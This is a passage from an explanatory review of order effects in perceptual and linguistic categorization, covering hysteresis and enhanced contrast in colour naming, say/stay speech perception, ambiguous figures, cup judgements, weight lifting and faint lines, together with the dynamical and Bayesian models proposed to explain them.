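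The shift in the experiments is much smaller than in this example, where the two switch points are four patches apart. A borderline region only half a patch or one patch wide would produce the right gap, but that seems too narrow for blue and green. More likely, people follow the rules only some of the time. If the borderline region were four patches wide and people otherwise switched at its midpoint, following the rules on about 14 to 25 per cent of runs would produce the gaps in the second experiment.

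A more serious weakness is that the theory could have explained hysteresis just as well. If speakers ranked being informative above being accurate, they would save "green" for patches that are strictly green and stretch "blue" as far as patch 10. *Perceptual Ambiguity and the Sorites* had already noted that speakers who judge tolerantly in favour of their first answer will switch late and those who judge strictly will switch early. We can use the 2013 result to choose the ranking, but it tests the theory only if there is some other reason to think people put accuracy first. Experimenters could look for such a reason by rewarding accurate answers in some runs and informative ones in others, to see whether the switch moves.

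### Uncertainty about a sharp boundary

Epistemicists can explain the same early switch without strict and tolerant meanings. On their view, "blue" has a sharp boundary, and people switch early because they don't know where it lies. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge requires a margin for error, so a patch is clearly blue only if all sufficiently similar patches are blue. Suppose again that the boundary lies between patches 8 and 9 and the margin is two patches. People can then know that patches 1 to 6 are blue and that patches 11 to 15 are not, but they can't know whether patches 7 to 10 are blue.

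This gives the same three groups of patches as the table, with "knowably blue" in place of "strictly blue". A cautious person going through the patches in rising order would stop saying "blue" at patch 7 because they no longer knew that the patch was blue. They wouldn't know that it was green either, so the epistemicist needs a further rule to explain why they switch to "green" instead of keeping "blue". But the other account needs a ranking of rules to explain the same choice, so the early switch doesn't favour either account. The matching task doesn't favour either one because it uses no colour word, so people don't have to choose between strict and tolerant use or guess where a hidden word boundary lies.

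The compound sentences are more useful for choosing between the accounts. If people are only uncertain where "blue" stops, they should reject "blue and not blue" for every patch. Someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed doesn't know whether it shows heads, but does know that it isn't both heads and not heads. People's agreement with the contradiction in the middle of the series therefore favours the strict and tolerant account. An epistemicist could reply that people used the sentence loosely, to say that they couldn't decide. An experimenter could test this by adding the sentence "I can't tell whether the square is blue". If the epistemicist is right, people should prefer the new sentence and stop agreeing with the contradiction.

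The symmetry of people's answers raises another problem for epistemicism. Switch points of 0.48 and 0.52 are equally far from the middle of the series, and people's use of "blue" seems to give no more reason to call the middle patch blue than to deny that it is. Critics ask what could then put that patch on one side of a sharp boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson answers that truth and falsity are not on a par, because a sentence is false whenever nothing makes it true. So where usage is evenly balanced, the patch is not blue. By the same reasoning, it would not be green either. People in the naming task had to choose one of these two names, so both possible answers for the middle patch would be false. This is a strange result for a task that people manage without difficulty, although an epistemicist can accept it.

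The strict and tolerant account also has sharp boundaries. In the example, the definitions start from a classical boundary between patches 8 and 9 and produce two more, between 6 and 7 and between 10 and 11. Égré's 2011 paper shows that the classical boundary is unnecessary if the definitions start from probabilities instead. A patch is strictly blue if the probability that people judge it blue is at least β, and tolerantly blue if that probability is greater than a lower threshold, α. This still leaves sharp boundaries at α and β. Égré accepts them as an idealization, but thinks it is a milder one than a single hidden boundary. If the two boundaries are some distance apart, no patch that people ought to call blue is next to one that they ought to call not blue.

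Égré, Ripley and Verheyen (2019) continue to use probabilities in *The Sorites Paradox in Psychology* to describe how small differences between items affect whether people put them in the same category. More recently, Égré has argued that vagueness in words is best explained by open meaning combined with ignorance. Someone judging whether Safia is tall may be unsure of Safia's height and must also settle on a threshold for "tall", which the word's meaning leaves open. A person judging patch 8 could likewise be unsure of its exact shade and free to decide where "blue" stops. If so, the early switch may come partly from caution about the shade and partly from a choice about how to use the word.

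### Coarse steps, learned directions and colour words

The experiments used only fifteen shades from clear blue to clear green. Kamp's argument for a late switch assumes that people can hardly tell neighbouring shades apart. If they can see the difference, they have less reason to repeat their last answer. The experiments therefore do not show whether hysteresis would appear in a finer series. With 100 shades between the same ends, a shift in either direction would also be easier to measure, because the gaps of 0.04 and 0.07 would come to about four and seven shades.

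To stop people from learning the direction of a series, experimenters would have to make the runs less predictable, for instance by starting them at different places. Using a finer series would not prevent this learning. If enhanced contrast disappeared from the naming task once the runs were less predictable, expectation would be its likely cause, and strict and tolerant meanings would not be needed to explain the early switch.

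The experiments also tested only colour words, and the results may not carry over to speech sounds or to words such as "tall". Blue and green are neighbouring categories, each with clear examples that nearly everyone recognizes. "Tall" has no best example of that kind, but Égré notes that people's standard for it depends partly on their own height. That standard doesn't come from the series, so it might stay fixed during a run, as the visible end colours did.

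## “Say” and “stay”: a speech series heard in both directions

When a sound is halfway between "say" and "stay", people nearly always hear one word or the other, not a blend like blue-green. Betty Tuller, a speech researcher at Florida Atlantic University, studied order effects using a series of sounds that ran from one word to the other. Listeners who went through the series in both directions showed hysteresis and enhanced contrast about equally often. Tuller's group then built a mathematical model in which the same listener can show either pattern.

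### A silence that turns into a "t"

To say "stay", a speaker briefly blocks the flow of air after the "s". An experimenter can imitate the "t" by inserting a silent gap into "say". Tuller, in *Categorization and Learning in Speech Perception as Dynamical Processes*, writes that people hear "say" when the gap is 20 milliseconds or shorter and "stay" when it is 60 to 80 milliseconds. The change comes abruptly, somewhere between 30 and 50 milliseconds.

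People find it very hard to tell apart two gaps on the same side of this boundary, but they easily hear a difference of the same size across it. Psychologists call this categorical perception. The speech series is therefore less like a sorites series of colours than it first seems, because neighbouring sounds are easiest to tell apart where the listener has to switch between “say” and “stay”.

In *The Nonlinear Dynamics of Speech Categorization*, Tuller, Case, Ding and Kelso (1994) joined a natural "s" to a synthetic "ay" and varied the gap between them from 0 to 76 milliseconds in steps of 4, which gave 20 sounds. In some runs the gap grew from 0 to 76 milliseconds and then shrank back to 0, and in others it shrank first and then grew. Listeners heard five runs of each kind and ten random orders, and pressed a key for "say" or "stay" after every sound. Their answers in the random orders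 matched those of earlier studies, so they were hearing the sounds in the usual way.

Each run had two switch points, one on the way out and one on the way back. The experimenters compared these with each other and not with the switch point in random order, so hysteresis here means only that the switch to "stay" came at a longer gap than the switch back to "say". Enhanced contrast means that the switch to "stay" came at a shorter gap. Hysteresis and enhanced contrast were about equally common, and a critical boundary was much rarer.

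Chance alone could produce the same proportions. Suppose order has no effect on a listener's average boundary, but each switch point varies randomly with a standard deviation of 6 milliseconds, or one and a half steps. The two switch points in a run will then coincide only about 18 per cent of the time, and the remaining runs will divide equally between hysteresis and enhanced contrast.

Tuller rejects this explanation because the proportions changed in a predictable way during the session. The clearest evidence comes from a later experiment in which each person heard only one run. Hysteresis was more than three times as common as either other pattern, so it must have occurred in over 60 per cent of runs. It made no difference whether the gap grew or shrank first. The 1994 listeners' first runs gave much the same result. Since hysteresis and enhanced contrast were equally common over the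 whole 1994 session, enhanced contrast must have become more frequent after the first run.

One possible reason is that repetition led listeners to anticipate the change, as it may have in the colour experiments of Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley. If repetition is the cause, the first run is the better guide to everyday life, where people usually go through a gradual change only once.

### Two valleys

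The model describes what the listener hears with a single number, x, which is positive for "say" and negative for "stay". It changes according to the equation

dx/dt = −k + x − x³

The left side is the speed at which x changes, and k is a number that increases with the length of the gap. The same equation can be pictured as a landscape whose height at each point is

V(x) = kx − x²/2 + x⁴/4

The variable x changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of this landscape, so it moves like a ball rolling downhill through thick syrup and stops at the bottom of a valley, where the percept is stable.

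To find the valleys, we set the speed to zero, which gives k = x − x³. This curve has a local maximum at x = 1/√3, or about 0.577, where its slope, 1 − 3x², is zero. Its height there is 1/√3 − 1/(3√3) = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. By symmetry, it has a local minimum of about −0.385 at x ≈ −0.577. For any k between about −0.385 and 0.385, three values of x satisfy the equation. The outer two are valleys and the middle one is the top of the hill between them, so both "say" and "stay" are stable. Outside this range, there is only one valley.

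As an invented example, suppose k increases evenly from −1 when there is no gap to 1 when the gap is 76 milliseconds. At the start of a rising run, there is only the "say" valley, at x = 1.32. When the gap reaches 23 milliseconds, k passes −0.385 and a "stay" valley appears, but a hill between the valleys keeps the ball in the "say" valley, so the listener continues to hear "say". At 38 milliseconds, k is 0 and the valleys are equally deep. The "say" valley doesn't disappear until 53 milliseconds, when k passes 0.385 and the ball rolls into the "stay" valley at x = −1.15.

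As the gap shortens again, the ball remains in the "stay" valley until that valley disappears too, at 23 milliseconds. A gap of 40 milliseconds therefore sounds like "say" when the gaps are lengthening and like "stay" when they are shortening. This effect, called hysteresis, comes from what the listener hears and doesn't require a habit of repeating an answer.

Listeners get tired or distracted, which the model represents as random pushes on the ball. To leave the "say" valley, the ball has to climb 0.25 when k is 0, but only 0.025 when k is 0.3, at a gap of about 49 milliseconds. A small push can then make the listener switch before the valley disappears. Repeating a sound near the boundary creates more chances for such a push.

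Case, Tuller and colleagues (1992) tested this prediction in *Evidence for bistability in the region of perceptual boundaries* and found that more repetitions near the boundary did bring more spontaneous changes in what people heard. But this is weak support for the model, because a listener who answered at random near the boundary would also change their answer more often if they heard the sound more times.

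### The term added for enhanced contrast

Random pushes can bring the two switch points closer together, but on average they cannot make people switch early in both directions. Tuller and colleagues therefore let k depend on more than the gap:

k = k₀ + λ + ε/2 + ε·θ(n − n_c)·(λ − λ_f)

λ is proportional to the length of the gap, λ_f is its value at the far end of the run, and k₀ sets the percept at the start. The number n counts the repetitions the listener has perceived so far. The function θ is 0 until n reaches a critical value, n_c, and 1 from then on. Tuller places this change at the middle of the run, where the series turns back. The number ε stands for learning, linguistic experience and attention.

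In the first half of the run, the last term is zero, and k changes by the same amount as λ. In the second half, k changes 1 + ε times as fast. When the run returns from a long gap, k therefore falls quickly and the "stay" valley disappears sooner. The term ε/2 also raises k from the start, so the first switch happens earlier. The table continues the example above, with k₀ at −1 and λ increasing from 0 to 2 as the gap grows to 76 milliseconds.

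| ε | Switch to "stay" on the way up | Switch back to "say" | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 53 ms | 23 ms | Hysteresis |
| 0.77 | 38 ms | 38 ms | Critical boundary |
| 1 | 34 ms | 40 ms | Enhanced contrast |

Changing one number in the model can thus produce all three patterns. The critical boundary pattern is rare in the model because it occurs only when ε is close to one particular value.

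At first, however, the added term fitted enhanced contrast without explaining it. Tuller acknowledges that the group needed the term to bring enhanced contrast into the model. Nothing about the two valleys requires k to change faster after the series turns back. The experimenters also did not measure learning or attention separately, so they could choose ε to match whatever pattern a listener showed.

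In the example, runs that start with the longest gap never show enhanced contrast if k₀ stays at −1, whatever the value of ε. Producing the effect requires a lower k₀ in those runs than in runs that start without a gap. The equation allows this because k₀ depends on the starting percept, but it adds one more number that can be adjusted to fit the result.

### Does repetition strengthen or weaken a sound?

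The added term did lead to a new prediction, that the sound without a gap should seem a better example of "say" at the end of the run than when the listener first hears it. In the last row of the table, k is −0.5 the first time and −2.5 at the end, which makes the "say" valley steeper.

Case, Tuller and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluation of a dynamical model of speech perception*, asked eight listeners to identify each sound and rate how good an example of the word it was. They published the full study in 1995. As predicted, listeners rated the same sound higher at the end of a run than at the start, whichever end of the series the run started from. Ratings did not differ in this way for the two sounds on either side of the turning point, which come close together in the run.

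The result was surprising because earlier work on selective adaptation had shown that hearing one speech sound many times makes people less likely to hear later sounds as that one. Eimas and Corbit showed this in 1973 with a series from "ba" to "pa". The voice starts later after the lips open in "pa" than in "ba". After hearing a clear "pa" over and over, people needed a longer delay than before to hear "pa", which means the boundary had moved towards the repeated sound.

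*Continuous dynamics in behavior reveal interactions between perceptual warping in categorization* (Bidelman and Carter, 2023) describes one explanation, selective adaptation, in which the brain has detectors for different speech sounds and each detector responds less after repeated use. A long series of "say" sounds would then weaken the response of the "say" detector, and the listener would switch to "stay" early. Selective adaptation could therefore produce enhanced contrast without Tuller's extra term, but it doesn't obviously explain why the last "say" of a run would seem better than the first.

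Case and colleagues also tested runs in which the gap changed randomly between the first and last presentations, and the difference in ratings disappeared. This counts against the idea that people are just cautious when they rate the first sound. But listeners may still be comparing the last sound with the ones before it. The last "say" of a run follows several sounds with slightly longer gaps, and it may seem especially clear next to them because it has no gap. The ratings would then depend on recent contrasts, and could be explained without k changing faster in the second half.

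Another experiment tried to separate the effects of gradual change and repetition. If a listener switched to "stay" at the sixth sound of an ordinary run, the next run played the first sound five times, then the sixth sound and the rest of the series. Both runs therefore had five "say" sounds before the sixth. If hysteresis were only a habit of repeating the last answer, the listener should switch at the same place in both runs. Selective adaptation predicts a switch at the same place or earlier in the second run. Tuller reports overwhelming evidence that only gradual change increases hysteresis, and a later experiment extended the result to the direction of changes in pitch.

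As described, this experiment is weaker evidence against a habit of answering than it first appears. Tuller counts a pair of runs as hysteresis when the switch came later in the gradual first run than in the second. But the second run goes straight from the first sound to the sixth, so to switch earlier in that run, the listener would have to hear the first sound, a clear "say", as "stay". It's hard to see how that could have happened often.

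Leonardo Lancia and Bodo Winter proposed a different model in 2013. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Interactions across time scales in speech perception*, it combines fast changes in perception with slower processes such as learning and habituation, which here means getting used to a sound, not the tendency to repeat an answer. Such a model could explain why people switch early without a sudden change in the middle of the run, because the effect of repetition would build up gradually.

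### A sentence with two meanings

Raczaszek, Tuller and colleagues (1999), in *Categorization of Ambiguous Sentences as a Function of a Changing Prosodic Parameter*, found hysteresis in the meaning of a whole sentence. "Pat or Kate and Bob will come" can mean that Bob is coming with one of the other two, or that either Pat will come alone or Kate and Bob will come together. Speakers usually distinguish the two by timing, pausing after "Kate" for the first meaning and after "Pat" for the second.

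The experimenters varied the pauses and the vowel lengths in twelve steps. From one end of the series to the other, "Pat or" went from 0.64 to 1.53 times as long as "Kate and". People listened to the series in one direction and then back again, choosing a meaning after each sentence.

In the first experiment, only five of nine listeners showed the usual S-shaped curve when they heard the items in random order. The others may have relied on cues that the experimenters did not manipulate, such as intonation. The analysis included only those five listeners and ten of the sixteen in a second experiment.

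| | Hysteresis | Enhanced contrast | Critical boundary | No switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment (20 runs) | 13 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Second experiment (40 runs) | 26 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

Hysteresis occurred in 65 per cent of runs in both experiments. If hysteresis and enhanced contrast were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 6 would occur about once in 2,000 experiments, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 6 about once in six. Runs by the same person are not independent, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker, but chance is a much less plausible explanation here than for the even split between "say" and "stay".

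Raczaszek and colleagues suggest that enhanced contrast was less common than in 1994 because people heard far fewer items and the items were more complex. This explanation fits the prevalence of hysteresis in the first "say"–"stay" run. The instructions may also have reduced enhanced contrast. Before each run, the experimenters stated the meaning of the first sentence and assured people that there was no set pattern, so listeners began with a definite answer and had less reason to expect a change.

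In random order, too, most people were more likely to hear a given meaning if they had just heard the same one. This tendency was strong in a listener who showed hysteresis in all four ordered runs. It was absent in two listeners who accounted for four of the six cases of enhanced contrast in the second experiment. People may therefore differ in how readily they give up an interpretation, whatever order the items come in.

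The second experiment also measured how long people took to answer. In the two-valley model, a valley becomes shallow just before it disappears, and the ball takes longer to settle in it. Listeners did answer more slowly as they approached a switch. But people are often slow to judge borderline cases, so this alone doesn't favour the model.

A more specific prediction is that answers become faster right after the switch, because the ball is then in a deeper valley. The average time did fall, from 2,778 milliseconds just before the switch to 2,574 just after it, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p < 0.07).

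### Listeners who switch late and listeners who switch early

The main result of Carter, Buder and Bidelman's *Nonlinear dynamics in auditory cortical activity reveal the neural basis* (2022) was that people differed from one another. Fifteen listeners judged seven vowels ranging from the "u" of "hoot" to the "a" of "hot" while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. One block used random order, one ran from "u" to "a", and one from "a" to "u". Each listener heard every vowel 100 times in each block.

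On average, the order did not significantly move the switch point. But the researchers classified nine listeners as showing hysteresis, four as showing enhanced contrast, and two as showing neither. An average can hide such effects because late and early switches cancel out.

It is less certain which group was larger. The researchers sorted listeners with an index called Yule's Q, which runs from −1 to 1. They define it as positive when a person answers "u" more often in the series that starts from "u" and "a" more often in the series that starts from "a". This pattern is hysteresis, because the listener keeps giving the starting answer for longer. Yet they label the nine people with negative values as showing hysteresis and the four with positive values as showing enhanced contrast, so either the definition or the labels must be reversed. If the labels are wrong, most of these highly practised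 listeners switched early, as expected if enhanced contrast grows with repetition.

Carter and colleagues also describe each person's pattern as highly stable, because switch points in the first and second halves of the trials correlated at 0.86. This shows that people kept their boundaries in roughly the same place. But a person who always switched near the "u" end would contribute to a high correlation even if their order effect changed direction halfway through. To show that the order effect was stable, the researchers would have to compare the difference between the two directions in the first half with the difference in the second.

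In the recordings, the brain's response to the middle vowel was larger in random order than in the series from "u" to "a", even though the vowel was the same in every block. This difference appeared about 320 milliseconds after the vowel began, and the researchers traced it to auditory cortex and areas in the frontal lobes. Only activity in the frontal areas correlated with how far a person's switch point moved. Auditory cortex usually stops responding to a sound after about 250 milliseconds, so Carter and colleagues concluded that the order effect involves later processes such as attention and memory. With only fifteen listeners, the correlations are uncertain, and brain activity did not differ significantly between the hysteresis and enhanced contrast groups.

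Bidelman and Carter later found signs of an earlier effect in an online experiment in which 29 people moved a mouse towards "u" or "a" as they listened. Again the order did not shift the average switch point, although individual listeners differed greatly. In the ordered series, listeners' hands were closer to the final choice within 100 milliseconds of the start of the sound. Bidelman and Carter take this as a sign that order affects hearing itself, but leave open whether the cause is a change in hearing or a bias in deciding.

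Expectation could explain the early movements. Someone who has just heard the second vowel of an ordered series can predict the third and start moving towards an answer before hearing it properly. Bidelman and Carter suggest that some listeners expect the category to change soon while others expect it to continue. The first group would then switch early and the second late. An experimenter could test this by asking listeners before each sound which vowel they expect, and checking whether their predictions match the direction of their order effect.

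## Ambiguous figures, faces, cups and weights

The same people can switch late with one kind of material and early with another. Liaci, Fischer and colleagues (2018) found hysteresis (late switching) with a drawing of cubes and enhanced contrast (early switching) with a face. Order effects also appear with cups, weights and faint lines. Eline Van Geert and Johan Wagemans study two opposite influences that could explain why the effects vary. People's judgements move towards what they have just perceived and away from what they have just been shown.

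### A face and a lattice of cubes

Thirteen people judged nine versions of the Mona Lisa that ran from sad to happy and differed only in the curve of the mouth. They also judged nine versions of a lattice of Necker cubes, which are line drawings of a cube that people see as if from above or from below. Dimming some of the lines favours one view, and the middle version, with all lines equally bright, fits both. Each picture stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds, and people pressed a key to say what they saw. They went through each series ten times in rising, falling and random order.

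The face series produced enhanced contrast. When the faces went from sad to happy, people began to answer "happy" at a sadder face than in random order, and when the faces went from happy to sad, they began to answer "sad" at a happier one. All thirteen people showed a difference in this direction. The share of "happy" answers to the same face differed by up to 34 percentage points between the two directions.

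Liaci and colleagues report hysteresis with the cubes in ten of twelve people. The largest difference between the two directions was 17 percentage points, half as large as with the face. People who started with the cubes seen from below switched late, but people who started with the view from above switched at the same place as in random order.

Liaci and colleagues attribute this to a long-standing preference for the view from above. When the drawings were shown in random order, people chose that view about 80 per cent of the time for the lattice that fits both views. They switched to the other view only when the drawing fitted it much better, and by then recent experience could perhaps not delay the switch any further.

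Anticipation probably doesn't explain the difference between the face and cube results. The two series were equally predictable, and the experimenters alternated between them, so a general habit of switching too soon should have affected both. It could still have affected the face series more, because a person can decide to call a half-smile happy slightly early but has less control over which way a cube appears to point.

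The size of a person's order effect with the face did not predict the size of their order effect with the cubes. But with thirteen people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

Liaci and colleagues attribute the opposite directions to how long people look at clear cases before the switch. In earlier studies of ambiguous figures, people who looked at a clear version for up to 20 seconds tended to see the next figure the same way, and longer viewing had the opposite effect. With faces, the effect may reverse much sooner, since looking at one for 160 milliseconds can already affect how the next one looks. In the cube series, people saw clear versions for about 4.8 seconds before reaching the middle. Van Rooij and colleagues used 17 lattices instead of nine, which doubled this viewing time, and found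 enhanced contrast.

But twice the time is still only about ten seconds, well within the range where the earlier studies found the opposite. The longer series also had smaller steps. To find out which mattered, an experimenter would have to vary the viewing time and keep the number of steps the same.

### Cups of 176 widths

"Cup" is a vague noun, and a wide enough cup could equally be called a bowl. In *Violation of Leggett–Garg Inequality in Perceiving Cup-like Objects and Cognitive Contextuality*, Zhan, Khrennikov and Zhu (2024) showed three groups of 31 Mandarin-speaking students 176 drawings of a container and asked whether each object was a cup. The container was always two units high, and the width of its base ranged from 0.50 to 4.00 units in steps of 0.02. The groups saw the drawings in rising, falling or random order of width.

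This is closer to a true sorites series than the fifteen shades in the colour experiments, because each step is only a hundredth of the object's height. Each student also went through the series only once, so they could not learn where it would end from earlier runs.

Zhan and colleagues report that order heavily affected whether people called the same object a cup. They describe this as a kind of hysteresis, but they use the word for any difference between the two directions, so it does not imply that people switched late. They tested whether answers to a given width differed among the three orders, and both late switching and enhanced contrast would produce such differences.

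A second experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the order effect. Ninety other students saw the drawings in random order and imagined the object holding coffee, rice or cut flowers. Those who imagined coffee accepted a larger range of widths as cups, but imagined use made a significant difference at fewer widths than the order of the drawings had.

There are two reasons for caution. About nine of 176 tests would reach significance by chance at the 5 per cent level. Different students also saw each order, so a few with a broad idea of a cup could have raised one group's answers across many neighbouring widths.

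Zhan and colleagues also used an inequality from quantum physics. Count "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, and choose three widths, x, y and z, from narrowest to widest. Let C(x,y) be the average product of people's answers to x and y. Then

K = C(x,y) + C(y,z) − C(x,z)

cannot exceed 1 if each person has a fixed answer to each width. When someone's answers to x and z agree, that person contributes either 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 or −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. When the answers to x and z differ, the first two products cancel, and the contribution is again 1. Zhan and colleagues took each of the three averages from a different order and found that K exceeded 1 in 36 per cent of cases.

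This is weaker evidence than it seems. If order has no effect and everyone switches exactly once, K is exactly 1 within each group, and chance differences between the groups will push the combined value above 1 about as often as below it. The tests at individual widths are therefore more useful, and Zhan and colleagues agree that comparing the answers directly gives more reliable information than the inequality.

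### Weights that leave the family

People can also categorize objects without naming them. In *Motor memories of object dynamics are categorically organized* (Cesanek, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), participants held a robotic handle that simulated the weight of objects they saw in virtual reality. They had to pull up on an object just hard enough that it would not move when released. The force they applied before the release therefore showed how heavy they expected the object to be.

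Four of the objects were cylinders of different sizes but the same density, which made them a "family". At that density, a fifth cylinder of middling size would have weighed 900 grams. When it weighed 1.2 kilograms, people kept pulling as if it weighed about 900 grams, even after lifting it forty times. When it weighed 1.5 kilograms, they began to treat it as an exception and came close to the right force within five to ten lifts.

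For two further groups of nine people, the odd cylinder kept its starting weight for twenty lifts, then became 50 grams heavier or lighter every eight lifts. The table compares the force these people used at the end with the force used by people whose odd cylinder stayed the same weight throughout.

| Final weight | Force needed | Constant weight | Gradual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 kg | 14.7 N | 13.2 N | 11.0 N (rising from 1.2 kg) |
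| 1.2 kg | 11.8 N | 9.2 N | 11.7 N (falling from 1.5 kg) |

This is hysteresis in both directions. A cylinder that began as a family member tended to remain one, even at a weight that people otherwise treated as an exception, and a cylinder that began as an exception remained one at a weight that people otherwise failed to learn.

The evidence is stronger for falling weights (p = 0.0014) than for rising ones (p = 0.043). In the rising group, the average force of 11.0 newtons was somewhat above the 9.7 predicted from the family, so some people may have switched. This is plausible because, in an online version with 196 participants, some of those who encountered the heaviest cylinder learned its weight and others did not, with few in between. Slow learning could also account for part of the delay, since people lifted each new weight only eight times.

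However, an earlier category does not always last. Another group learned the weight of the 1.2-kilogram cylinder on its own before handling the four family members. The force they used for that cylinder then dropped towards the force predicted from the family, and they never fully relearned its weight. People kept treating the cylinder as an exception when its own weight changed gradually, but not when the whole family was suddenly introduced.

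### Faint lines

Hysteresis can affect whether people see something at all. In *The stabilization of visibility for sequentially presented, low-contrast objects*, Hock and Schöner (2023) showed eight observers a faint line that jumped to a new place every 360 milliseconds. The line's contrast with the background rose or fell by 0.008 at each jump. They again used the modified method of limits, so the observers had no earlier answer to repeat.

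At the same final contrast, observers saw the line more often if the contrast had been falling than if it had been rising. The effect was large and consistent, with an average difference between the two directions of about 1.9 times its standard deviation across observers. There was no random series, so we cannot tell how much each direction contributed.

In another experiment, the contrast stayed the same, and what observers saw at one moment strongly affected what they saw at the next. They saw the line at the start of 62 per cent of trials, and after that the chance of a change was only about 4 per cent per jump. Over eight jumps, this gives a 28 per cent chance of at least one change. If each jump had been independent of the last, a line that was visible at the start would have disappeared at some point in 98 per cent of trials.

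Hysteresis became weaker when the line stayed longer at one contrast. Showing the starting contrast four times instead of once made observers lose sight of the line sooner in falling series, but it made no difference in rising ones. Hock and Schöner explain that only a visible line gradually reduces the response of the cells that detect it. When they showed the final contrast four times, the difference between rising and falling series was no longer significant. The extra time gave observers more chances to switch between seeing and not seeing the line, so a pause in a gradual change can remove most of the delay in switching.

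### Attraction and repulsion

A person who has gone through seven bluish patches in an ordered series has both looked at a lot of blue and judged a lot of patches to be blue. To separate the effects of looking and judging, experimenters need a stimulus that people sometimes see one way and sometimes another.

In *Same stimulus, same temporal context, different percept* (2022), Van Geert, Moors and colleagues used grids of dots, following a method that Sergei Gepshtein and Michael Kubovy introduced in 2005. People see such a grid as rows, usually running in the direction in which the dots are closest together. When the spacing is similar in two directions, the rows can appear to run either way. Each of 75 participants saw a grid for 800 milliseconds, reported the direction of the rows, and then judged a second grid in which three directions were equally likely.

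The first grid had two opposite effects on how people saw the second. People tended to see the second grid's rows running in the direction they had just seen in the first. But the more strongly the first grid's spacing had favoured a direction, the less likely they were to see that direction in the second. Van Geert and colleagues call the first effect hysteresis and the second adaptation. Attraction and repulsion are clearer names, because hysteresis in an ordered series is the late switch that results when attraction is stronger than repulsion.

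Attraction was stronger in this task. Having just seen a direction multiplied the odds of seeing it again by about 10. Going from the spacing that least favoured a direction to the one that most favoured it divided those odds by about 3. Almost everyone showed both effects, and individual differences were largely stable when participants returned one or two weeks later.

Attraction comes partly from perception and partly from the act of deciding. In a control task, the first grid was a random scatter of dots with no rows, and people still had to choose a direction. They then tended to see the next grid in the direction they had chosen, though this effect was much weaker than in the main task. The response options changed places from trial to trial, so people were not just pressing the same key again.

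Gepshtein and Kubovy had a simpler explanation, in which a single cause produces both effects. Suppose people are sometimes inclined, for a few seconds, to see rows running in a particular direction. Someone who sees that direction even though the spacing favours another must have a strong inclination at that moment, and will probably see the same direction in the second grid. Someone who sees the direction that the spacing favours may have no inclination. Comparing these two people would suggest attraction to the last percept and repulsion from the last stimulus, even if the first grid had no influence on how they saw the second.

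This kind of inclination cannot explain enhanced contrast in ordered series, because the experimenter chooses the order and the inclination is equally likely to go in either direction. So the results with the Mona Lisa are separate evidence for some kind of repulsion. Brain scans by Schwiedrzik and colleagues also linked attraction and repulsion to different networks. But people with strong attraction tended to have strong repulsion too, with a correlation of about 0.68, which suggests that the two share at least one cause.

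Van Geert, Ivančir and Wagemans (2024), in *An efficient Bayesian observer model of attractive and repulsive temporal context effects*, therefore propose two separate but related processes. In their model, seeing a direction makes a person expect it again, which causes attraction. Evidence for a direction also leads the visual system to represent similar directions more precisely, and noise in this representation shifts later percepts away from that direction. The model reproduced both effects in simulations. But they chose the settings to match the earlier data and built in the link between the two processes, so the simulations show only that this explanation could work.

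### How the two influences add up

In the grid experiment, the effects of attraction and repulsion added together on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of "green" are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "green" to the probability of "blue". They are 0 when both answers are equally likely and positive when "green" is more likely.

The same addition can explain all three patterns in the earlier blue–green example, where the log-odds of "green" at patch x are x − 8 in random order. In rising order, a person who has said "blue" so far feels an attraction of size a towards "blue" and a repulsion of size r away from it. The log-odds become

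x − 8 − a + r

which is 0 at patch 8 + a − r. In falling order, the signs are reversed and the switch comes at patch 8 − a + r.

| Attraction (a) | Repulsion (r) | Switch in rising order | Switch in falling order | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 | Hysteresis |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | Critical boundary |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 9 | Enhanced contrast |

In the first row, a person has a 27 per cent chance of calling patch 8 green in rising order and a 73 per cent chance in falling order. In the second row, the chance is 50 per cent in both orders. A critical boundary therefore doesn't show that people ignore what came before, because two strong influences may be cancelling out. This happened in one version of the 2024 model, where Van Geert and colleagues gave attraction and repulsion almost equal weight.

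The pattern can also change if only one influence grows. Suppose attraction is always 1.2 and each clear blue patch adds 0.2 to the repulsion. After four clear patches, repulsion is 0.8 and the person switches 0.4 of a patch late. After eight, repulsion is 1.6 and the person switches 0.4 of a patch early. This could be why nine lattices of cubes produced hysteresis and seventeen produced enhanced contrast.

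### What tips the balance

Longer exposure to clear cases seems to favour repulsion. The best evidence is the experiment with faint lines, because Hock and Schöner deliberately varied how often the starting level appeared. Repeating that level weakened hysteresis but did not turn it into enhanced contrast. The comparison between nine and seventeen lattices suggests a stronger effect, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

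Practice has less consistent effects. In the "say"–"stay" experiments, enhanced contrast became more common after the first run. But Van Geert's thesis chapter *Hysteresis and adaptation* reports a task in which people categorized unfamiliar shapes that changed gradually from one form to another, and repulsion weakened in the second half. Perhaps people relied less on recent shapes once they knew the two categories well. In the same task, everyone showed attraction, but some people showed no repulsion. Neither influence was strongly related to scores on a questionnaire measuring tolerance of ambiguity.

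The way people answer may matter too. Liaci and colleagues describe studies in which people decided whether to pick up an object with one hand or two. People showed hysteresis when they grasped the objects and enhanced contrast when they answered in words. This fits the colour experiments, in which people switched earlier when naming colours than when matching them, and the lifting experiment, which involved no words and produced hysteresis.

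Another possible factor is whether an item can fall between the two categories. A face can be slightly happy and a patch can be blue-green, and both kinds of item produced enhanced contrast. People see a cube from above or from below, with nothing in between, and the shorter cube series produced hysteresis. But the longer cube series did not, and neither did about half of the "say"–"stay" runs, although people nearly always heard one word or the other.

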